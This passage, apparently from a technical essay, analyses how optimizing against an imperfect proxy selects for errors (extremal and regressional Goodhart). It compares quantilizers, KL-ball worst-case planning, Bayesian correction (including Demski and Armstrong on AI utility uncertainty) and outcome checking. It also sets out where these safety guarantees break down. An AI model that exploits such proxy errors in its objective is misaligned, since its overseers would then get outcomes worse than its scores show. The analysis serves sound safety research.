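The last assumption concerns η, which analysts usually choose by some measure of fit. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) lists SafeBayes and several other families of methods, which use data already collected. In the straight-line example with a flat prior, there would be no more reason for SafeBayes to lower η than there was for the normal mean.

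Zafar and Nicholls recently proposed choosing η with a posterior predictive check, which compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that this fails for linear models with normal noise, the kind of model in the example. If the noise variance is known, the check gives the same result for every η. If it is unknown and the analyst uses the standard uninformative prior, the result doesn't depend on the data, so the choice of η is fixed before any data are collected.

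To respond to a selected error, a rule for η would need true outcomes at the options that search selects. Li and Luo (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, study a setting that provides them. In Bayesian optimization, a computer looks for the maximum of an unknown function by fitting a flexible model to the points tried so far, picking a promising new point, measuring the function there and refitting. Their power is the square root of

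(v + σ²)/(v + e²),

with a maximum of 1, where v is the average uncertainty of the model's predictions, σ² is the noise variance and e² is the average squared error at the points tried. When the model errs by more than it expected to, the power falls.

The best evidence that tempering can help a search comes from Li and Luo, who compared tempered and ordinary versions on 61 test problems, under four kinds of noise and with three rules for picking the next point. Tempering won on more problems than it lost in nine of the twelve comparisons and tied in one. Its clearest win was 39 problems to 17, under normal noise. With heavy-tailed noise, the results were mixed. In a small illustration with two equally high peaks, the search with η = 0.1 had found the region of a peak after ten steps, while searches with higher values of η were still concentrating on lower areas. The tempered model stayed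 uncertain about untried points, so the search kept exploring them.

Li and Luo say they mainly target wrong estimates of uncertainty, not a model of the wrong form. Their proof assumes that the model can represent the unknown function. A poor result at one point then lowers the forecasts near it and leaves distant forecasts mostly unchanged. The straight line can't adjust this way. Their formula gives a power of 1 for past treatments, where the squared error equals the line's noise estimate of 0.0033. It gives 0.058 for the first choice at t = 1, where the error is 0.995 and uncertainty about the slope is negligible. This low power clearly signals a problem, but the slope remains positive and the company's next choice is again t = 1.

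Someone who has true outcomes at the selected options can also average them to estimate the value of the choice. Old records often contain enough of these outcomes for a softened choice. Of 1,000 evenly spread records, about 100 lie in the top tenth, and their average outcome estimates the quantilizer's value of 0.909 with a standard error of 0.017. This estimate uses a model only to rank the treatments. The method doesn't work for the maximizer, because no past treatment was exactly 1.

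### An inequality that does carry over

There is one result that applies to beliefs and choices alike. Let ρ be any distribution over options, and let D be its divergence from the base. Now reweight the base by e^(λX), for some λ > 0, where X is the error. The result is the KL-regularized policy of someone who wants to maximize the error instead of the score. The divergence of ρ from that policy is

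D − λE_ρ[X] + ln E_base[e^(λX)],

and a divergence is never negative. Rearranging gives

E_ρ[X] ≤ (D + ln E_base[e^(λX)])/λ.

The left side is the selected error. The inequality, known as the Donsker–Varadhan change of measure, holds for every ρ and every λ > 0, whether X is noise, misfit or both.

Statisticians use it to prove PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit how badly a randomly drawn predictor will do on new cases. In *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) and *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), the options are predictors, the base is the prior and ρ is the posterior. X is the amount by which a predictor's loss on the training data understates its true loss. For a given λ, the ρ that minimizes the bound is the prior times e^(−λ × average training loss). With log loss and λ = ηn, this is the tempered posterior.

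One argument for tempering concerns a selected error, the optimism that comes from picking parameters that happened to fit the sample. But the proofs control E_base[e^(λX)] by averaging over the training samples that might have occurred. For a predictor fixed in advance, the gap between true and training loss is noise with mean zero, and it shrinks as the sample grows. A fixed error in a proxy has no such randomness to average over, so someone has to measure or assume E_base[e^(λX)] for that proxy.

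If the error is normal over the base, with mean zero and standard deviation s, then ln E_base[e^(λX)] = λ²s²/2. The best choice of λ is √(2D)/s, which gives

E_ρ[X] ≤ s√(2D).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves the same bound for the gain in reward, and we only need to replace the reward with X to apply it to the error. The table compares the bound at s = 1 with what best-of-n selects.

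| Options searched | Divergence | Bound on selected error | Selected error if scores are all error | Selected error if scores are half value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 1.54 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 | 2.29 |

The bound is nearly tight when the scores contain only error. When they also contain value, as in the last column, the search selects partly for value, and the selected error is about a third below the bound.

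Thicker tails weaken the guarantee. For exponential error with its mean subtracted, the reward paper's method adds a term equal to the divergence, which raises the bound for best-of-100 from 2.69 to 6.30. The selected error is 4.19 when scores consist entirely of error. For heavy-tailed error, E_base[e^(λX)] is infinite for every λ > 0, so the inequality gives no bound. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues' theorem that large scores are then possible with almost no divergence.

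### How much of extremal Goodhart the inequality covers

The inequality covers fixed errors concentrated in a rarely visited region, provided that the base visits the region and the size of the errors is known. Both conditions hold for the straight line. Using the full distribution of the line's errors over past treatments, the inequality gives a limit of 0.45 on the disappointment of any policy with a divergence of 2.30 nats. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 has that divergence and an actual disappointment of 0.036. At 4.61 nats the limit is 0.76, and the quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an actual disappointment of 0.49.

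Wahi gives a simpler version that needs only the range of the errors. If the largest and smallest errors differ by M, the average error can move by at most M√(D/2) from its value under the base. For the line, M is 1.01, so at D = 2.30 nats the limit is 1.08, which is more than the largest error of any treatment. That is too loose to be useful, and a useful limit depends on knowing how rare the bad region is.

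This may not show up in ordinary records. In the earlier example, 10,000 records would almost certainly contain none of the one-in-a-million options with a huge error, so the company would calculate the limit from the normal formula. If the huge error is always 10, the correct limit for the best of 100 is 3.54 instead of 2.69, a modest difference. For the best of ten million, it is about 10 instead of 5.50, so the calculation is least reliable when the search covers the most options.

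The inequality is even less useful when ordinary options almost never fall in the bad region. Wahi points out that a language model usually gives some positive probability to every possible text, so divergence stays finite even for behaviour that no realistic sample would contain. In the earlier example, scores are standard normal, and V equals U up to 6 and is zero beyond it. The base exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws, and best-of-100, with a divergence of 3.62 nats, does so about once in ten million. But a different policy with the same divergence could exceed 6 in 20% of draws, for an average disappointment of about 1.2. Tempering would not prevent this, because the model fits every record perfectly and an analyst would have no reason to lower η.

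## Which arguments for limiting optimization allow for selected errors?

A limit on KL divergence constrains only the average log ratio between the policy's probabilities and the base's, so it can allow a very large change in one small region. A policy could therefore stay within 3.62 nats of the base and still turn a one-in-a-billion failure into a one-in-five event. A quantilizer limits the ratio separately for every option. With q = 0.01, no option becomes more than 100 times as probable as under the base, so scores above 6 occur at most about once in ten million draws.

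Three other arguments also deal with selected errors directly. The first relies on planning for the worst nearby model, the second on correcting forecasts with a full model of the error, and the third on measuring the true value of the chosen options. The four arguments depend on different premises about the error.

### Quantilizers and the safety of the base

Let c(x) be any harm that option x might do, with c(x) ≥ 0. A quantilizer gives x a probability of at most base(x)/q. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all options gives

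E_quantilizer[c] ≤ E_base[c]/q.

The proof doesn't use the proxy score, so the bound holds however badly the score measures harm. MIRI gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. If one in a million ordinary trading strategies would cause a crash, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks such a strategy at most one time in 10,000, even though its score doesn't account for crashes.

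To bound disappointment, let c equal the error X where the proxy is too high and zero elsewhere. For the straight line fitted to a treatment whose outcome peaks at 0.99, c averages 0.0049 over past treatments.

| q | Bound on disappointment | Actual disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.036 |
| 0.01 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| 0.001 | 4.9 | 0.94 |

The bound is almost exact at q = 0.01 because the top hundredth contains all the overrated treatments and hardly any others. At q = 0.001 it is useless, since no treatment's error exceeds 0.995.

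The quantilizer's guarantee holds for heavy-tailed errors as long as the average harm is finite. Suppose the error follows the power law P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, which has a mean of 1.5. At q = 0.01, the bound is then 1.5/0.01 = 150. A sharper limit is the average error in the worst hundredth of the base distribution, about 7, because a quantilizer can do no worse than pick exactly those options. A limit on KL divergence gives no such protection against power-law errors.

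No other rule with the same guarantee has a higher average score. For the guarantee to cover every possible harm, no option can be more than 1/q times as probable as it is under the base distribution. Within that limit, the average score is highest when the top-scoring options each get the maximum probability allowed, until the total reaches 1.

The main objection to quantilizers is that the base distribution must be safe. If one in 50 ordinary trading strategies would cause a crash, the upper limit on the probability of a crash at q = 0.01 is 200%, so a quantilizer could choose such a strategy every time. Wahi's proxy B has its worst error on the most common output, and a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks that output every time.

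One reply is that the base can be a record of decisions whose risks people already accept. If a company's past decisions caused a serious accident once in 100,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will cause one at most once in 10,000, and the company can decide whether the gain is worth the added risk. But it takes a long record to show that the accident rate is this low. A thousand past decisions without an accident are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of three per thousand, which would raise the limit on the quantilizer's accident rate to 3%.

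A chooser who quantilizes each of ten steps separately at q = 0.1 can make a particular ten-step plan ten billion times as probable as it is under the base distribution. Total expected harm still rises at most tenfold if the harm from each step depends only on that step, but the limit is ten-billion-fold if harm depends on the combination of steps. Sampling from the top tenth of whole plans restores the tenfold limit, but the chooser then has to generate and score whole plans.

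### Setting q from measured errors

The bound also helps with choosing q. If the average positive error over the base is at most k, the quantilizer's true value is at least its average score minus k/q. In the straight-line example this comes to

0.995(1 − q/2) − 0.0049/q,

which is highest at q = 0.099, where it guarantees 0.896. The average outcome there is 0.909, practically the best possible, so the line's errors on past treatments supply the guidance on q that its slope could not.

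But the company has to estimate k, and only about ten of every 1,000 records come from the overrated region. Suppose it has 1,000 independent records and knows that no error exceeds 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can be from the true mean, adds 0.039 to the estimate at 95% confidence. With k = 0.044, the best q is about 0.30. The guarantee falls to 0.70 and the actual outcome to 0.84, which is still much better than choosing a treatment at random or choosing the one with the highest forecast.

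A more general proposal starts from a model that gives a probability distribution for each option's true value instead of a single score. Held-out data from the base provide an upper limit B on the model's average log loss. The loss can be negative, so the chooser adds a constant A to make it non-negative and then treats it as a harm. After quantilizing, the average of loss plus A is at most (B + A)/q. The chooser looks for the distribution over options with the best worst case across all assignments of true values that satisfy this limit. That distribution is often a quantilizer, but it can also leave out top-scoring options whose values are too uncertain.

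This ties the amount of optimization to how well the proxy has performed, so a better proxy justifies a harder search. But it doesn't remove the temptation to search slightly past the limit, since each small step further usually raises the score visibly.

### Planning for the worst nearby model

A second argument allows the model to be wrong, but only by a limited amount. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed it for macroeconomics, drawing on control theory. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2015) adapts it to Bayesian statistics. The analyst starts with a belief p and assumes that the truth lies in a "ball" of distributions whose KL divergence from p is at most C. The analyst then compares actions by their highest expected loss under any distribution in the ball, rather than by their expected loss under p.

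To find the worst distribution r for an action with loss L, imagine an opponent who maximizes

E_r[L] − D(r‖p)/λ,

where λ rises with C. The solution is r ∝ p·e^(λL). This is the calculation that produced the KL-regularized policy, except that the opponent searches for bad outcomes instead of high scores. Watson and Holmes assume bounded losses, which keeps the worst case finite. With heavy-tailed losses it would be unlimited, even for a tiny ball.

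If the loss is normal under p with standard deviation s, the worst case is the average loss under p plus s√(2C). Suppose action A has an average loss of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 3, while action B has an average loss of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Action A is better under p, but B is better in the worst case once C exceeds 0.00125 nats. Watson and Holmes found a similar reversal in a fictitious decision about public funding for a vaccine. Keeping the existing treatment had a slightly lower expected loss but more variable losses, and vaccination became the better choice at a very small C.

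The KL penalty on a policy also has a worst-case interpretation, in which the score is wrong instead of the belief. For any policy π,

E_π[U] − β·D(π‖base)

is the lowest true value that π can have if the errors satisfy E_base[e^(X/β)] ≤ 1. The change-of-measure inequality with λ = 1/β shows that the value can't be lower, and the error X = β ln(π/base) makes it exactly this low. A KL-regularized policy is therefore the best choice for someone who expects the worst error of this kind. If E_base[e^(X/β)] is greater than 1, the guarantee falls by β times its logarithm.

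For the straight line, the highest KL guarantee is 0.63, at β = 0.2, and the policy's actual outcome averages 0.79. The quantilizer's guarantee, which used the same full knowledge of the errors, was 0.896. The KL guarantee is weaker here because the exponential gives rare, large errors far more weight than a plain average does. For the same reason, heavy-tailed error removes the guarantee.

### When the ball is too small

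With a lot of data, a posterior can become very concentrated. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, point out that a ball of fixed radius around it is then very small and gives "a (probably) fake impression of robustness".

Their formulas show how serious this can be. Suppose an analyst estimates a mean from n measurements with variance 1, and the loss is the squared error. With C = 1, the formulas give a worst-case expected loss of about 4.5/n, which is 0.045 for 100 measurements and 0.00045 for 10,000. But if the instrument reads 2 units too high, the actual squared error is about 4 in both cases.

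The straight line has the same weakness. With 300 evenly spread records, noise of variance 1 and a flat prior, the slope has a posterior standard deviation of 0.1, so its worst-case value at radius C is 0.995 − 0.1√(2C). This reaches zero at a radius of about 50 nats, or about 5,000 nats with 30,000 records. The robust choice is still t = 1 at any smaller radius, because the worst-case slope is positive, and moves to t = 0 at a larger one. As with tempering, no setting leads to t = 0.99.

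Bastani and colleagues raise this objection against papers in their survey. Of the 53 papers that relied on a fitted model, three protected their decisions by assuming the worst parameter values near the estimated ones. That protection depends on the model having the right form.

Papamichalis, Ruane and colleagues (2026) show in *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* that, for squared loss and a small radius C, the worst-case loss rises with √C, at a rate that depends on the posterior variance of the loss. A fixed radius therefore makes a smaller and smaller allowance for error as the posterior narrows. One possible repair is to let the radius grow with the data. In the example of the faulty instrument, a radius proportional to n would keep the allowance from shrinking to zero.

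The analyst could also put the ball around the forecast for an outcome, whose spread doesn't vanish with more data. If every outcome has a noise variance of 1, this lowers each treatment's forecast by √(2C). Like a shared bias, this reduction is the same for every treatment, so t = 1 still ranks first. To change the choice, the reduction has to be larger for some treatments than for others, so the analyst needs some idea of where the model fails.

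Watson and Holmes regard the choice of radius as an open problem and take the loss function as given. Robert and Rousseau suspect that analysts can choose the radius only case by case. They suggest, for example, admitting only distributions that could have predicted the actual data. This restriction would help with the faulty instrument only if some data revealed its bias.

### A worst-case argument for tempering

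One form of tempering does follow from the worst-case argument. Watson and Holmes show that, when forecasting the next observation under log loss, the worst-case forecast is proportional to f^(1 − λ), where f is the ordinary forecast density and λ is between 0 and 1. This makes a normal forecast less confident by multiplying its variance by 1/(1 − λ), but it leaves the mean unchanged, so someone who picks the treatment with the highest expected outcome will still make the same choice.

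Watson and Holmes also use a KL ball to derive the posterior of Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, which weights parameters by e^(−λ × total loss). Grünwald (2016), in *Contextuality of Misspecification and Data-Dependent Losses*, objects that the minus sign makes this posterior the best case in the ball, with the lowest expected loss, rather than the worst. Guarding against the worst case also makes little sense for data the analyst has already seen, because there is no uncertainty about them.

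In Grünwald's view, such posteriors work because they favour parameters with a small loss on past data, and those parameters are likely to have a small loss on new data from the same source. That explanation doesn't cover the options that a search selects.

### Correcting forecasts with a full model of the error

A chooser with a correct prior and a correct model of the error doesn't need to limit the search, because posterior means are still correct on average after selection.

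Abram Demski accepted a version of this argument, as it applies to regressional Goodhart, in *Embedded Agency*, but withdrew the claim in a later essay, *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (Demski, 2019). The essay responds partly to Stuart Armstrong's proposal that an AI should represent its uncertainty about human goals as a probability distribution over utility functions, each of which assigns a value to every outcome.

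Demski's central objection concerns realizability, the assumption that one of the hypotheses under consideration is true. A Bayesian never expects to be disappointed according to their own prior, but their forecasts may still be consistently too high. Without realizability, updating on past results doesn't guarantee that this bias will go away. The chooser could also require forecasts to be calibrated, meaning that no simple correction based on the forecast would improve it. Demski thinks this largely deals with regressional Goodhart, because a calibrated learner eventually stops accepting estimates that have often been too high. Calibration can't deal with extremal Goodhart, because the learner has rarely or never seen results at the extremes.

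The choice can then depend heavily on the prior, as in the earlier example of a proxy that is exact up to a score of 6. Suppose a chooser gives probability p to the hypothesis that value drops to zero above 6, and no past option has scored above 6, so the data can't change p. The chooser prefers an option scoring 10 to one scoring 6 if 10(1 − p) is greater than 6, that is, if p is below 0.4. With p = 0.1, the chooser forecasts a value of 9 for the higher-scoring option but gets 0 if the drop is real. Disappointment averages zero only across cases in which such drops occur one time in ten.

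Searching harder makes this worse. If the search finds an option scoring 1,000, the chooser will take it unless p is at least 0.994. A fixed amount of doubt therefore gives little protection, because a high enough score will outweigh it. The prior has to become more sceptical as scores rise, and ordinary data can't show how quickly.

Demski also asks why averaging many imperfect utility functions should produce one that is safe to optimize. Suppose values run from 0 to 1, and the true function has weight w in the average. One option scores 0 on the true function and 1 on all the others, and a second option scores the reverse. Their average scores are 1 − w and w, so the optimizer picks the first option whenever w is below ½, even though its true value is 0. Demski notes that real candidates would probably agree more than this, because each had to seem plausible to receive any weight.

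Armstrong's reply to Demski makes three points:

- Armstrong agrees that realizability is necessary, but plans to secure it by definition. If the right utility function is whatever a specified procedure would construct from a person's preferences, a large enough set of candidates must contain it.
- The chooser doesn't have to foresee every future problem. It needs preferences that will recognize a problem as one when it arises.
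- The threshold of ½ assumes that the true function is roughly linear in resources. If losing something essential causes a steep drop in value, the optimizer has a strong reason to avoid that loss. For example, with a weight of 0.1, a loss of 20 by the true function lowers the average by 2, which is more than the other functions can make up if their combined gain is at most 0.9.

Demski agreed that such information could reduce the problem but was not sure it could remove it. Demski preferred methods that don't require the true function to be among the candidates, partly because people may not have an exact utility function. The exchange leaves the third point dependent on knowing which losses are steep, so the argument doesn't protect an analyst who omits one of them.

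### A wrong prior as another proxy

The *AISC team report* develops Demski's doubt about averages. The ideal objective is the posterior mean under a belief that captures everything the designer knows. But the agent has only an estimate of that belief, so it maximizes an estimate of the ideal objective. That estimate is also a proxy, and maximizing it selects options whose estimated value is too high.

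The agent could add a distribution over possible errors in its belief, but that distribution would also be an estimate. The AISC team hope that Bayesian reasoning will narrow the first gap, but doubt that further layers would help. If another layer captured the designer's knowledge better, the original belief must have captured it badly.

One of the team's examples has "safe" options with small errors and "unsafe" options with large ones. Suppose true values are standard normal, safe options have no error, and 1% of options are unsafe, with normal errors of standard deviation 3. An option that scores 3 is probably safe, and the average true value at that score is 2.58. At a score of 5, the average is only 0.52, because the option is almost certainly unsafe. A chooser who knows the 1% figure therefore prefers the option scoring 3. If the chooser instead believes that only one option in 100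 million is unsafe, they pick the option scoring 5, expecting a value of 5.0, and get 0.52 on average.

Here the chooser could correct the mistake by checking a few hundred ordinary options. The AISC team worried that the best-looking options usually lie far from those with known values, so the prior matters most where there is least evidence to correct it. They took this as a reason to study softer optimization as an alternative.

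### Checking the outcomes of selected options

The remaining argument needs no model of the error, because it measures V on the options that search selects. Old records can sometimes provide the measurement. Let π be the policy under evaluation, and weight each past outcome by

w(x) = π(x)/base(x).

Averaging w(x)·V(x) over the base gives the average of V under π, because base(x) cancels. This is the inverse probability weighting that Bansak and colleagues applied to refugee placements.

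According to Bastani and colleagues, for this to work the analyst must know how likely past decision-makers were to choose each option, and that probability can't be zero for any option that π chooses. The analyst must also use records that played no part in choosing the policy.

The main cost is variance. For best-of-n with continuous scores, N past records carry roughly as much information as

N(2n − 1)/n²

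new trials of the policy. A thousand records are worth about 190 trials for n = 10, 20 for n = 100 and 2 for n = 1,000. In the straight-line example with n = 100, the line forecasts 0.985, and the weighted average from 1,000 records estimates the true value of 0.63 with a standard error of about 0.12. That is accurate enough to expose the error. The augmented version (AIPW) has a standard error of about 0.15, because the line is least accurate where the weights are largest.

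Bastani and colleagues mention several ways to reduce the variance, such as grouping similar treatments or keeping the new policy close to the old one. Quantilizers keep the policies close by never letting a weight exceed 1/q. This cap limits both the harm and how much a single record can influence the estimate.

New trials avoid the weights, but some harms are too rare or too serious to discover this way. If an option causes a disaster once in 10,000 uses, 100 trials will miss it 99% of the time, and any trial that reveals the disaster also causes it. Small-scale or simulated trials can help, but their usefulness depends on whether they resemble full use.

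Choosing options by their trial results also brings back the optimizer's curse. If a company tests 20 equally good options and keeps the one with the best result, that result will be too high by 1.87 standard errors on average. This error comes from noise in the trials, so a new trial of the winner gives an estimate without this bias. A fixed error in the original proxy can't return this way, as long as the trials measure the true value and not another proxy.

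### What the four guarantees require

| Argument | What the chooser must know | With heavy-tailed error | If the relation changes at extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | The average harm or positive error under the base | Holds if that average is finite | Holds if the average includes the harm from the change |
| Worst case in a KL ball | A radius that covers the truth or, for a KL penalty, the average of e^(X/β) | Fails, because the worst case is unlimited | Holds only if the radius or average allows for the change |
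| Full Bayesian correction | The right prior and error model at the scores that search reaches | Holds if the model has the right tail | Holds only if the prior gives the change the right probability |
| Checking outcomes | Past choice probabilities and outcomes, or results of new trials | Right on average if the mean is finite, but possibly very imprecise | Holds if the records or trials reach the region |

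The first and last arguments work well together. The company with 1,000 records could start at q = 0.30 and run 1,000 new trials on treatments drawn from the top 30%. Those trials would include about 33 overrated treatments instead of ten. By applying the same confidence calculation to the new trials, the company could lower q to about 0.18, which would raise the average outcome from 0.84 to 0.89. Further rounds would allow a narrower selection, although each limit has its own 5% chance of being wrong.
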